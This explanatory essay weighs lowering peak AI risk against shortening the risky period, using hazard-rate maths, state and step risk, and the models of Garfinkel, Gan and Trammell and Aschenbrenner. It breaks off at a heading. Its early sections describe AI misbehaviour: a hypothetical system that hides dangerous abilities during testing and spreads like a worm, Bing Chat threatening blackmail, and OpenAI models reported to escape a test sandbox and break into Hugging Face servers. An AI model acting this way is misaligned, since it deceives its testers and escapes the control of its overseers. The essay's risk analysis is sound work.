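# Should AI safety interventions lower peak risk or shorten the period of elevated risk?

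## What does it mean to lower the peak or shorten the risky period?

AI safety interventions are research programmes, technical safeguards, laws and agreements meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Much of the thinking behind them treats the danger as temporary, growing while AI systems gain abilities that nobody yet knows how to control and shrinking once protections are good enough. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, expressed a similar idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) when he wrote that humanity is entering a "rite of passage".

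If the danger is temporary, an intervention can lower its peak or shorten the risky period. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes of equal cost. A monitoring programme would lower the peak by putting better oversight on the most capable systems during the worst months. Each of those months would carry a smaller chance of disaster, though there would be just as many of them. A research programme would not make the worst months any safer, but it would shorten the risky period by delivering a reliably safe way to build such systems a couple of years earlier.

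Few real programmes have only one of these effects. Monitoring, for example, may also shorten the risky period, because it turns up examples of misbehaviour that researchers can learn from. But the funder still has to know which effect they are mainly paying for, and that takes a clearer idea of what the danger is.

### How unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe

Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the concern in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI* (2023), a talk he gave at a London conference. He began by explaining how developers make general-purpose AI systems, the kind behind today's chatbots. They first train a model on a vast amount of material collected more or less indiscriminately from the internet. The model learns to imitate this material and picks up abilities that nobody specifically asked for. Garfinkel called this "cranking the handle". Developers then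 adjust the model by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. This second step mostly changes how and when the model uses its abilities, and the abilities themselves can remain.

Some of these capabilities are dangerous. Garfinkel's near-term examples were manipulating people in conversation, writing code that exploits software flaws and giving useful advice on weapons. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because programmers have to write each function on purpose.

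The other ingredient is misalignment, a tendency of a system to use its abilities in ways that people do not want. It may arise because the model imitated bad behaviour in its training data or because developers rewarded the wrong thing, and sometimes nobody can explain it. Garfinkel's example was Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2023 produced messages threatening to blackmail and hack a user. Bing Chat could do very little of what it threatened, so the episode was only embarrassing. A highly capable system that did just what people wanted would be dangerous only if someone who meant harm used it. Garfinkel calls the combination of dangerous capabilities and misalignment "unsafe AI", and he had in mind catastrophes that no person intends.

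He gave a hypothetical example. In 2035 a company tests a system that can carry out long-term plans and far exceeds human skill at many tasks. The company believes it has removed the system's dangerous abilities, but the system still has them and is just not displaying them. Vast numbers of copies run with full internet access, too many for anyone to watch closely, and they keep learning and become less alike. Some start to use the dangerous abilities. By the time people understand how serious the problem is, the damage may already be done, or the copies may be spreading from machine to machine like computer worms.

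The case also depends on somebody having given the copies internet access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity as one of three requirements for loss of control, alongside sufficient capabilities and a harmful propensity. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

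The report found only early signs of the relevant capabilities, but that assessment predates the summer of 2026. That July, two OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models. Nobody had told them to, as the news site Infobae reported in *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it shows capability and misalignment occurring together in practice.

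### Hazard rate, peak risk and risky period

The usual measure of the danger is the hazard rate, which the economist Li Gan defines in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) as the monthly probability that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened already. One policy aimed at the peak is a cap of 1 percent a month on the existential risk each frontier company may run, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has offered as an option for regulators.

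The hazard rate assumes that the world has escaped catastrophe so far. Without this assumption, the chance that a catastrophe first strikes in 2050 could be small just because one has very probably struck by 2040, which wouldn't make 2050 safe. Because the hazard rate includes this assumption, it falls only if conditions have improved for a world that is still intact.

The risk curve plots the hazard rate from unsafe AI over time. Peak risk is the curve's highest value, and the risky period is the time when the hazard rate stays well above its earlier or later level. The total danger depends on the area under the curve, which reflects both the curve's height and the length of the risky period.

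Peak risk is a single number, but the length of the risky period depends on what level of risk counts as elevated. Suppose the hazard rate is 2 percent a month for three years, then 0.2 percent for another twenty, then almost nothing. The risky period lasts three years if the threshold is 1 percent a month and twenty-three years if it is 0.1 percent. Two people could agree on the whole curve and still disagree about whether an intervention had shortened the risky period, so a claim about length means little without a stated threshold.

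### Compressing the curve

The distinction between lowering the peak and shortening the risky period comes from the same talk by Garfinkel, given on 20 May 2023 at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on how to do the most good. He argued that in worlds where catastrophe is a real possibility and effort can still prevent it, the risk would rise and then, if people avoid catastrophe for long enough, fall back toward zero. He said the objective should be to "compress the curve" by lowering peak risk and bringing the risk down more quickly. He did not rank these two aims.

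Part of the work, on his account, is to shorten the time between when the risk emerges and when people have established "sufficient protections". Suppose catastrophically dangerous systems first exist in 2030 and sufficient protections in 2036. This six-year gap shrinks to five if safety researchers finish a year early, or if developers hold the dangerous systems back by a year while work on protections continues. If nobody starts that work until the danger is obvious, holding the systems back delays the protections too, and the gap is still six years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei attached the same condition to his own proposal for slowing down: "we must make wise use of the time we gain."

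The level of risk during the gap also matters. Garfinkel stressed that many protections may help even though they fall far short of eliminating the risk. His examples include unenforced safety standards, voluntary moratoriums, moderately reliable tests and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. None of these would close the gap, but they might make the years inside it less dangerous, and a weak measure can grow into a strong one. Alexander Saeri, who attended the talk and wrote it up as *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* (2023), gives the example of voluntary standards, with public reporting on which companies follow them, that governments could later adapt into law. Such standards would first lower the curve a little and later help to end the risky period.

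The curve is a sketch. Garfinkel attached no dates or probabilities to it, and Saeri presents it as a "toy model". The written record consists of Garfinkel's terse slides and Saeri's article, which he based on an audio recording, photographs of slides and an AI transcription. Garfinkel looked the article over quickly and judged it essentially accurate, but warned that it might depart from his meaning on smaller points. One such point may be where the curve ends. On the slide, risk falls back toward zero, while in Saeri's article it returns to "baseline", which could be well above zero. This difference matters because a risk that stays above zero keeps adding to the total.

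Later authors have put numbers on curves of this kind, but these rest on judgement. Gan bases his numerical scenario on estimates by the AI Futures Project and points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

### Three protective factors and four routes

What would bring the curve down? Garfinkel named three "protective factors".

Safety knowledge is what people know about detecting dangerous systems and building safe ones. An example is a test that reliably shows, before release, whether a new model has extremely dangerous capabilities. Defences limit the harm a dangerous system can do once it exists, for example by providing a dependable way to shut down a system that has started to misbehave. Constraints are rules or agreements about who may build or use which systems, and how fast. Garfinkel's example was a licensing regime like those countries already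 run for drugs, planes and nuclear reactors.

He added that protections "can substitute to some extent". If researchers know how to build safe systems and defences are strong, lighter government constraints can be enough, and if one kind of protection lags, people may have to rely more on the others. This complicates the choice between interventions, because the value of each depends on how far the others have progressed. A strict licensing regime, for example, is worth a great deal in a world without good defences but less in a world that has them.

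The substitution also has limits. A licensing authority can tell dangerous systems from harmless ones only as well as the available tests allow. If it can't tell them apart, it must either forbid a great deal or let nearly everything through. Garfinkel left open how much protection the world will need in total.

His three factors describe what protection consists of. He also listed four broad ways in which interventions can lower total risk:

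- shortening the path to useful protections, if the need for them becomes clear
- buying time until catastrophic risk emerges
- lowering competitive pressure during the period of risk
- increasing the capacity of institutions to make and carry out wise decisions

A shorter path to protections makes the gap end sooner, and extra time beforehand makes it start later. Garfinkel listed competitive pressure and the competence of leading institutions among the factors that affect the height of the curve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Under heavy competition, developers will therefore tend to test less just when testing matters most. Institutional capacity probably affects both the height of the peak and the length of the risky period, since a competent government would presumably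 make fewer mistakes at the peak and get protections in place sooner.

All four routes assume that people can change the risk curve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

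In the same essay he disclosed that his company was trying to buy some time. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This delay is hard to place in Garfinkel's scheme, which refers to buying time until the risk emerges. If catastrophic risk was still ahead in late 2026, the delay postponed it. If the risk had already emerged, the delay added weeks to the risky period in exchange for better protection later. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on whether danger builds up with time or comes with each new advance.

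### Probability and severity

In ordinary use, "peak risk" can mean the highest probability of harm or the highest combination of probability and severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in the second way (Article 3, European Commission's AI Act site). By that definition, risk could peak when a disaster is quite unlikely but would be exceptionally bad. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask readers to consider probability and severity separately, because people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic even when the severity should worry them just as much.

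Saeri's article does not separate the likelihood of a catastrophe from its impact. He writes about reducing "the peak risk of the worst harms", and in his conclusion he writes about reducing both the impact and the likelihood of a catastrophe. Garfinkel's slide shows "risk of catastrophe" going up and down, which is most naturally read as a probability.

From here on, peak risk means the highest hazard rate, or the highest probability per unit of time, of an unintended global catastrophe such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This definition holds severity fixed, so a defence counts as lowering the risk only if it makes such a catastrophe less likely. Monitoring that caught a rogue system when a hundred copies were running, instead of a hundred million, would lower the hazard rate by turning what would have been a catastrophe into an incident. A stockpile of food that helped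 some people survive a catastrophe would not lower the hazard rate, although it might still be worth having.

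## How do height and length combine into total risk?

The probability that a catastrophe ever happens depends only on the area under the risk curve. A programme that lowers the curve and a programme that shortens it are therefore worth the same if they remove the same area. This area is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. Call it H. The probability of catastrophe, P, is then

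$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

where e is a constant of about 2.718.

### Why only the area matters

To get through a year safely, the world has to get through every month safely. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month is about 0.99. The chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89, which leaves an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. Adding up the monthly risks would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a world that permanently loses control of AI in March can't lose it again in June.

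*Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on statistical models of falls, derives the formula by the same reasoning. It divides a period into tiny intervals and multiplies the chances of surviving each one. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches e to the power of minus H, the chance of surviving the whole period.

The probability of surviving the whole period is the product of the probabilities of surviving each month, so it doesn't matter whether the bad months come early or late. It also doesn't matter whether the danger is concentrated or spread out, as long as the area under the hazard curve is the same. A hazard rate of 6 percent a month for ten months has an area of 0.6, and so does a rate of 0.6 percent a month for a hundred months. Both give a 45 percent probability of catastrophe.

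The hazard rate is not a probability, though the difference is negligible at 1 or 2 percent a month. The difference matters at high rates. In Gan's numerical scenario, the hazard rate reaches 1.20 a month by the end of full-speed development. A month at that rate would mean a 70 percent probability of catastrophe, not 120 percent.

The formula covers only whether a catastrophe ever happens, so postponing the whole curve by ten years leaves P unchanged, though most people would still want the extra ten years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the same formula in *Existential Risk and Growth* to study whether faster technological progress endangers civilisation. In slides for a talk on that paper, they note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology even where this would not improve the odds of long-term survival (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025).

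### A worked example

Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero, rises in a straight line to 2 percent a month at month 30, and falls in a straight line back to zero at month 60. These numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. The curve is a triangle with an area of ½ × 60 × 0.02 = 0.6, so the probability of catastrophe is 45 percent. Various changes to the curve would have these effects:

| Change to the curve | Area | Probability of catastrophe |
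|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 45% |
| Halve the height throughout | 0.30 | 26% |
| Halve the length | 0.30 | 26% |
| Halve both | 0.15 | 14% |
| Cap the rate at 1 percent a month | 0.45 | 36% |
| Lower the whole curve by 30 percent and stretch it by half | 0.63 | 47% |

For a funder choosing between monitoring and research, the better option is the one that removes a larger proportion of the area for the same money. If the funder can afford to halve both height and length, the first halving lowers total risk by 19 percentage points and the second by only 12, because less risk is left to remove.

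A cap of 1 percent a month halves the peak but removes only a quarter of the area under the curve. It cuts off only the tip of the triangle, between months 15 and 45, and risk stays at 1 percent a month during that time. To remove half the area, as halving the risk in every month would, the cap would have to be about 0.59 percent a month.

A cap achieves more if the curve is a spike. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, and the last three contribute about 1.04 to the cumulative hazard, three quarters of the total. His industry-wide ceiling of 0.0492 a month would reduce that contribution to at most 0.15, if it did not add any months.

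If a measure does add months, it can increase total risk, as in the last row of the table. Risk in the worst month is 30 percent lower, but the danger lasts 90 months instead of 60, so the total goes up slightly. A curve that is 30 percent lower can stretch by about 43 percent, to just under 86 months, before total risk is back to where it started. Gan found a larger effect of this kind when he assumed that safety research was only a quarter as productive as in his main scenario. Development then had to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that the probability of catastrophe rose from 75 to 95 percent.

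### If the risk never reaches zero

The triangle ends at zero, but nobody knows whether the real hazard rate would fall that far. Suppose that from month 60 a rate of 0.05 percent a month, one fortieth of the peak, remains for a century. Those 1,200 months add 0.6 to the area, as much as the whole triangle, and raise the probability of catastrophe from 45 to 70 percent.

In this case, halving the height of the hump lowers the probability only to 59 percent. Ending the leftover risk after ten years instead of a hundred lowers it to 48 percent, nearly as good as preventing the hump altogether. So if the curve has a long tail, when the risk ends can matter more than how bad the worst months are. The tail is also easy to overlook. With a threshold of 0.1 percent a month, the risky period ends before month 60, when half of the danger is still to come.

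If the leftover rate lasted forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. The chance of avoiding one would be 5 percent over 500 years and about a quarter of 1 percent over 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-term survival is possible only if the area under the curve is finite, so the world must roughly be on track to grow ever safer. The rate doesn't have to reach zero. If it halved every ten years, it would add less than 0.09 to the area, however long one waited.

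The "baseline" in Saeri's article could be nearly harmless if it were low enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's risk from natural existential catastrophes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even at that upper bound, a century would add only about 0.0001 to the area. The leftover rate in the example is more than 5,000 times the bound.

Models of AI risk often leave out the danger that remains after the period of highest risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) counts hazard only during takeoff, the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. It assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an AI that capable, if still under control, can help align its successors. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also tests a version in which some danger continues after takeoff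 and fades as safety knowledge grows. In that version, a risk ceiling that used a year of delay lowered the probability of catastrophe by 52 percentage points, compared with 10.5 in the main scenario, although both started at 75 percent. The reduction was probably larger because the knowledge gained during the delay also lowers the danger after takeoff.

### If the whole curve is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the size of the hump is known, but people disagree about whether there is a hump at all. Garfinkel described three scenarios to deal with this uncertainty. In the bumper scenario, named for the bumpers on a bowling lane, the world avoids catastrophe almost regardless of what anyone does. In the shipwreck scenario, catastrophe is almost certain. In the tightrope scenario, the danger is serious, but careful action can avert catastrophe.

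The area under the curve is close to zero in the bumper scenario and very large in the shipwreck scenario, and effort makes little difference to the outcome in either. In the tightrope scenario, the outcome depends on what people do.

Suppose the area is either 1.2 or 0, with equal chance. The average area is 0.6, as in the worked example, but the probability of catastrophe is 35 percent (the average of 70 percent and zero) rather than 45 percent. An intervention that halves the area lowers the 70 percent to 45 and changes nothing if the area is 0, so the overall probability falls from 35 to 23 percent. This reduction of 12 percentage points compares with 19 when the area was certain to be 0.6. The intervention helps more than before if the danger is real, but there is an even chance that it doesn't help at all.

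### Should people act as if they are on the tightrope?

According to Saeri's write-up, Garfinkel concluded that people should mostly act as if they are in the tightrope scenario, "regardless of its probability", because their actions matter only in that scenario. The wording in Garfinkel's own slides is more cautious. There, Garfinkel recommends the assumption to people who already work on catastrophic AI risk, and says that tightrope scenarios deserve special attention "all else equal", even if the probability of being in one is "not very high".

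The argument is largely right for choosing between safety programmes. Suppose one programme would halve the area and another, at the same cost, would cut it by a quarter. If the area is 1.2, the gains are 25 and 11 percentage points. If there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the area is 1.2, and otherwise there is no danger, the expected gains shrink to about 1.2 and 0.5 points, but their ratio stays the same. Someone whose budget is already committed to AI safety can therefore rank these two programmes without considering how likely it is that the world is safe, or that it is doomed whatever they do.

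But the best programme on one tightrope may not be the best on another. Suppose one programme halves the area, and another closes off a single route to catastrophe, which removes a fixed 0.3 from the area. If the total area is 0.3, closing off the route eliminates the danger, while halving the area leaves a 14 percent probability of catastrophe. If the total area is 1.2, halving it is better, because it leaves a 45 percent probability instead of 59 percent. So even if we assume we are on a tightrope, we have to estimate how dangerous it is before we can choose between the programmes.

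Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan lists 75 percent from the AI Futures Project for a full-speed takeoff period, 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These figures refer to different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of how much the value of the same proportional improvement can vary. The last row is a hypothetical case in which catastrophe is nearly certain.

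| Starting probability | Area | Probability if the area halves | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 5% | 5 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 13% | 12 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 90% | 9 |

Halving the area under the curve reduces total risk the most when that risk starts at 75 percent. If it starts at 99 percent, the first halving lowers it by only 9 points, to 90 percent, but a second would lower it by another 22, to 68 percent. In a very dangerous world, lowering the curve and shortening it therefore reinforce each other, while in a moderately dangerous one each makes the other less valuable. A bad starting point is hopeless only if people can't achieve large enough reductions. Garfinkel's slides allow for this by distinguishing the scenarios according to how strong the necessary constraints would have to be.

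The argument also leaves out the burden of acting, which people bear even if the danger turns out to be small. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that burden for one policy, in which an AI developer moves computing power from its customers to safety research, more of it early in the takeoff period than late. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during that period, or about two months' worth. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was smaller to begin with. Customers lose the same share of services in both cases, but the risk falls by 24 percentage points in the first and only 11 in the second, and if there were no danger, they would lose those services without becoming any safer.

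Gan's result also supports the sound part of Garfinkel's argument. At either starting risk, this policy came within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also took computing power from capability research. So the choice between these ways of getting resources for safety hardly depends on how dangerous the world is, although the amount of safety they provide does.

Finally, people can put their effort into something other than AI. Suppose that for the same money a funder could be sure of lowering the risk of an equally bad pandemic by 1 percentage point. Halving an area of 1.2 lowers the risk by 25 points if the AI danger is real, so AI safety is the better choice for a funder who thinks the chance of that is above about 4 percent, and the pandemic work is better otherwise.

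## Does danger come from time spent at a level or from each step forward?

In the worked example, lowering the whole risk curve by 30 percent and making it last 50 percent longer left total risk slightly higher. Slowing AI development might do both or only one, depending on whether the danger comes from living alongside powerful systems or from building each new one.

Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a certain condition. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the greater the total risk from them. A step risk comes with a particular transition and ends when the transition is complete. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice*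 (2020), and his examples include the development of transformative AI.

Moving faster reduces state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. A stage that carries a risk of 1 percent a year adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard if it lasts twenty years, but only 0.1 if it lasts ten. Step risk comes from each advance, so ten advances that each carry a 2 percent risk add about 0.2 whether they take five years or fifty. If rushing makes people careless and raises the risk per advance to 3 percent, the total rises to about 0.3.

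Danger from AI plausibly comes from both time spent at a level and each step forward. As Gan points out, a model already in use has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. Training a stronger model also brings danger with the step itself, because it creates a system whose properties nobody knows yet.

### Counting danger by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with pure state risk. They assume that the hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology, which covers everything from vaccines to weapons. Call this level A, the hazard rate at that level λ(A), and the speed of progress Ȧ. The cumulative hazard is then

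$$H = \int \lambda(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\lambda(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

The left-hand integral adds up the danger year by year, and the right-hand one adds up the same danger level by level, multiplying the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there. The speed of progress is in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of levels reduces the danger from that range.

Doubling the speed of progress halves the length of the risk curve without changing its height. The total risk is therefore lower, though people living through the acceleration might think it a mistake because the dangerous levels arrive sooner.

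Standing still is the worst policy in this model, because the hazard rate stays constant forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

This result has two limits. A temporary acceleration can't help if higher levels of technology never become safe enough for the area under the curve to be finite. The result also applies only if all technologies speed up together, so it doesn't cover the case that worries most people in AI safety, where AI capabilities speed up and the means of controlling them do not.

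### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Why would higher levels of technology be safer at all? Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. In their second model, society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

$$\lambda = c\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

Here x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and c is a constant. The exponent α determines how quickly danger grows with technology, and β determines how quickly danger falls when society gives up consumption. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society that spent all its economic growth on safety could always lower the hazard rate.

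A planner chooses x to balance consumption against survival. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot compared with the future that a catastrophe would destroy, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in environmental economics, where pollution rises and then falls as income grows.

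In their illustrative simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because the ten years skipped carry a total risk of only about 1 percent.

Whether there is any chance of long-term survival depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough for the area under the curve to be finite, so survival is possible but not guaranteed. If γ is 1 or less, the planner never spends enough on safety and a catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on values above 1, which fit the evidence from macroeconomics.

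### Does rivalry spoil the argument?

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives the risk. According to the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology instead, and the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. In that model, the hazard rate rises with technology even if society keeps the same share of its consumption.

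Rivalry is harder to deal with. The model has a single planner who weighs consumption against survival, but governments and companies also take risks because they fear that a competitor will get ahead. Wealth doesn't remove that fear. The United States was the richest country when it built a vast nuclear arsenal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a similar result on safety spending, but adds that a lack of coordination could prevent it.

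Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can weaken or reverse their conclusion. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophe, even by conventional standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth.

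This fairly states what a critic would have to show, but for AI the critic may well be able to do so. A race between developers could be such a failure if it lasted through the most dangerous years. The result for pure state risk would still hold, since it doesn't involve a planner. But that result helps only if safer levels of technology lie ahead, and rivalry weakens the economic reason for expecting them.

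### When progress itself is dangerous

To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well as the level. If we leave out safety spending for now, the hazard rate and the cumulative hazard are

$$\lambda = c\,A^{\alpha}\dot{A}^{\zeta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H = \int c\,A^{\alpha}\dot{A}^{\zeta-1}\,dA$$

The exponent ζ measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. It falls by one in the formula for H because faster progress also means less time at each level. If progress doubles in speed through a range of levels, the part of the risk curve for that range changes as follows:

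| Exponent ζ | Height | Length | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved | halved |
| 1 | doubled | halved | unchanged |
| 2 | quadrupled | halved | doubled |

An exponent of 0 means pure state risk. With an exponent of 1, each advance carries the same risk however fast it follows the last. The economist Charles Jones made this assumption in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette. The exponent is above 1 if advances are more dangerous when they happen at once than when they happen one after another. That could be true of AI if, for example, a few safety teams had to test many new models at the same time.

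Safety spending raises the threshold. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative hazard as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety that year. The extra spending works well for measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, but less well for equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula exaggerates the effect.

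Stopping is safest if all the danger is step risk, because the later advances never happen. But if there is also any state risk, stopping forever eventually leads to catastrophe, and the safest speed is somewhere between stopping and advancing as fast as possible.

Suppose that the exponent is 2 and that, at today's speed, a certain stretch of progress carries a cumulative state risk of 0.01 and a cumulative step risk of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. At half the speed, state risk doubles to 0.02 and step risk halves to 0.02, so the total falls to 0.04, the lowest possible in this example. At a quarter of the speed, the total is back to 0.05, and it keeps rising as progress slows further.

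In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from the same version, quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against slowing down for a while, since the safest rate can be positive and still be well below the present one.

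### Protection that follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own result. Suppose the hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with the passing years, whatever happens to technology:

$$\lambda = A_t\,x_t, \qquad x_t = \frac{1}{(1+t)^2}, \qquad A_t = (1+t)^k$$

With k = 0.5, technology advances slowly enough for protection to keep ahead of it. The area under the curve is 2, and the chance of survival is 14 percent. With k = 1.5, the area is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Although all the risk here is state risk, acceleration is fatal because dangerous technologies arrive before the policies and tools that would have made them safe.

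So the effect of slowing AI depends on whether protection comes from technology or from time. Laws and international agreements take years to negotiate, and faster chips hardly speed that up. If most protection is of this kind, slowing AI gives it time to catch up, but if most of it comes from AI systems that help with safety research, slowing AI delays the protection too.

### Gan's hazard equation

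In his 2026 papers, Gan combines state risk, step risk and protection that grows over time in one equation for AI. The hazard rate at time t is

$$\lambda(t) = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

F is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is state risk, the hazard rate from having a model of that capability in use. The term k(F)Ḟ is step risk, where k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained and Ḟ is how quickly capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks by the same proportion. Increasing S by about 0.69 halves the hazard rate.

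Suppose there were no safety knowledge. The cumulative hazard would be

$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot{F}}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

In Gan's model, slowing progress raises the risk from time spent at each level. It doesn't change the total risk from steps forward, because step risk has an exponent of exactly 1. Delay therefore helps only through what people learn in the meantime, and without that learning it could only do harm. If rushed steps are more dangerous than careful ones, the model understates the case for going slowly.

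### The value of one more month

To see when waiting another month is worthwhile, suppose a developer pauses capability advances for one month, continues its safety research, and then proceeds exactly as it would have. Let R be the remaining cumulative hazard, m the safety knowledge gained during the month, and w the state risk of that month.

There is no step risk during the pause, since capability stands still, but the existing model continues to add w. Afterwards, the extra knowledge multiplies all the remaining danger by e to the power of minus m. For small m this removes a fraction m of it, or mR in total. The month lowers total risk only if

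$$mR > w$$

Gan's fitted value for m is 0.086, so a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8 percent of the danger ahead. That is a reduction of about 0.10 if the danger ahead is 1.2, but less than 0.01 if it is 0.1. With a state risk of 0.02 a month, a month's delay would be worthwhile in the first case and harmful in the second. In general, a month's delay is worthwhile if the danger ahead is more than about twelve times the month's state risk.

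In Gan's scenario, a month of delay at the start of the takeoff period saves 0.117 on balance, and delay becomes harmful after month 15.9. Working through his equations for other dates gives these values:

| Month of takeoff | Hazard ahead (R) | Saved by a month's knowledge (mR) | State risk of the month (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
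| 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Delay stops reducing total risk while two thirds of the danger is still ahead. Waiting becomes harmful mainly because the existing model is by then so dangerous that living with it for another month adds more risk than the month's research removes. This result depends on the danger ending when takeoff ends, which gives the developer a reason to hurry, and on the developer keeping the dangerous model running during the pause. If the developer could withdraw the model from use, w would be smaller and waiting would reduce risk for longer.

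The value of a month also depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and a month at the start saves 0.255. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual rate, and the month saves about 0.06 by the same formula. If nobody learns, m is zero and every month of delay adds danger.

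The rule also applies to Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model by at least six weeks. Provided competitors don't advance the frontier in the meantime, the delay lowers total risk if six weeks of safety work remove more future risk than six more weeks with today's models add, but nobody has measured either amount.

### When to deploy

Gan credits this condition to a 2021 model by Binder and to later work by Bostrom. Binder asked when to deploy a powerful AI system, given that waiting has its own risks.

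In a simple model, developers have a system they could deploy now, and deploying it carries a one-off danger D, measured as cumulative hazard. Each month of safety research reduces D by a fraction m, but each month of waiting carries a background risk b from other causes, such as pandemics or war. The developers should wait while mD is greater than b and deploy when the two are equal. If research reduces the danger by 5 percent a month and the background risk is 0.1 percent a month, they should deploy when D has fallen to about 2 percent.

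This is the same comparison as Gan's, with D in place of the danger ahead and b in place of the month's state risk. In the deployment problem, the risk of waiting comes from the rest of the world, so it needn't change as AI improves, while in Gan's model it comes from AI systems already in use and rises steeply with their capability. A developer who has built a very dangerous system and can keep it safely switched off is closer to the deployment problem, while one who already has millions of copies running is closer to Gan's model.

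### Where Gan's numbers come from

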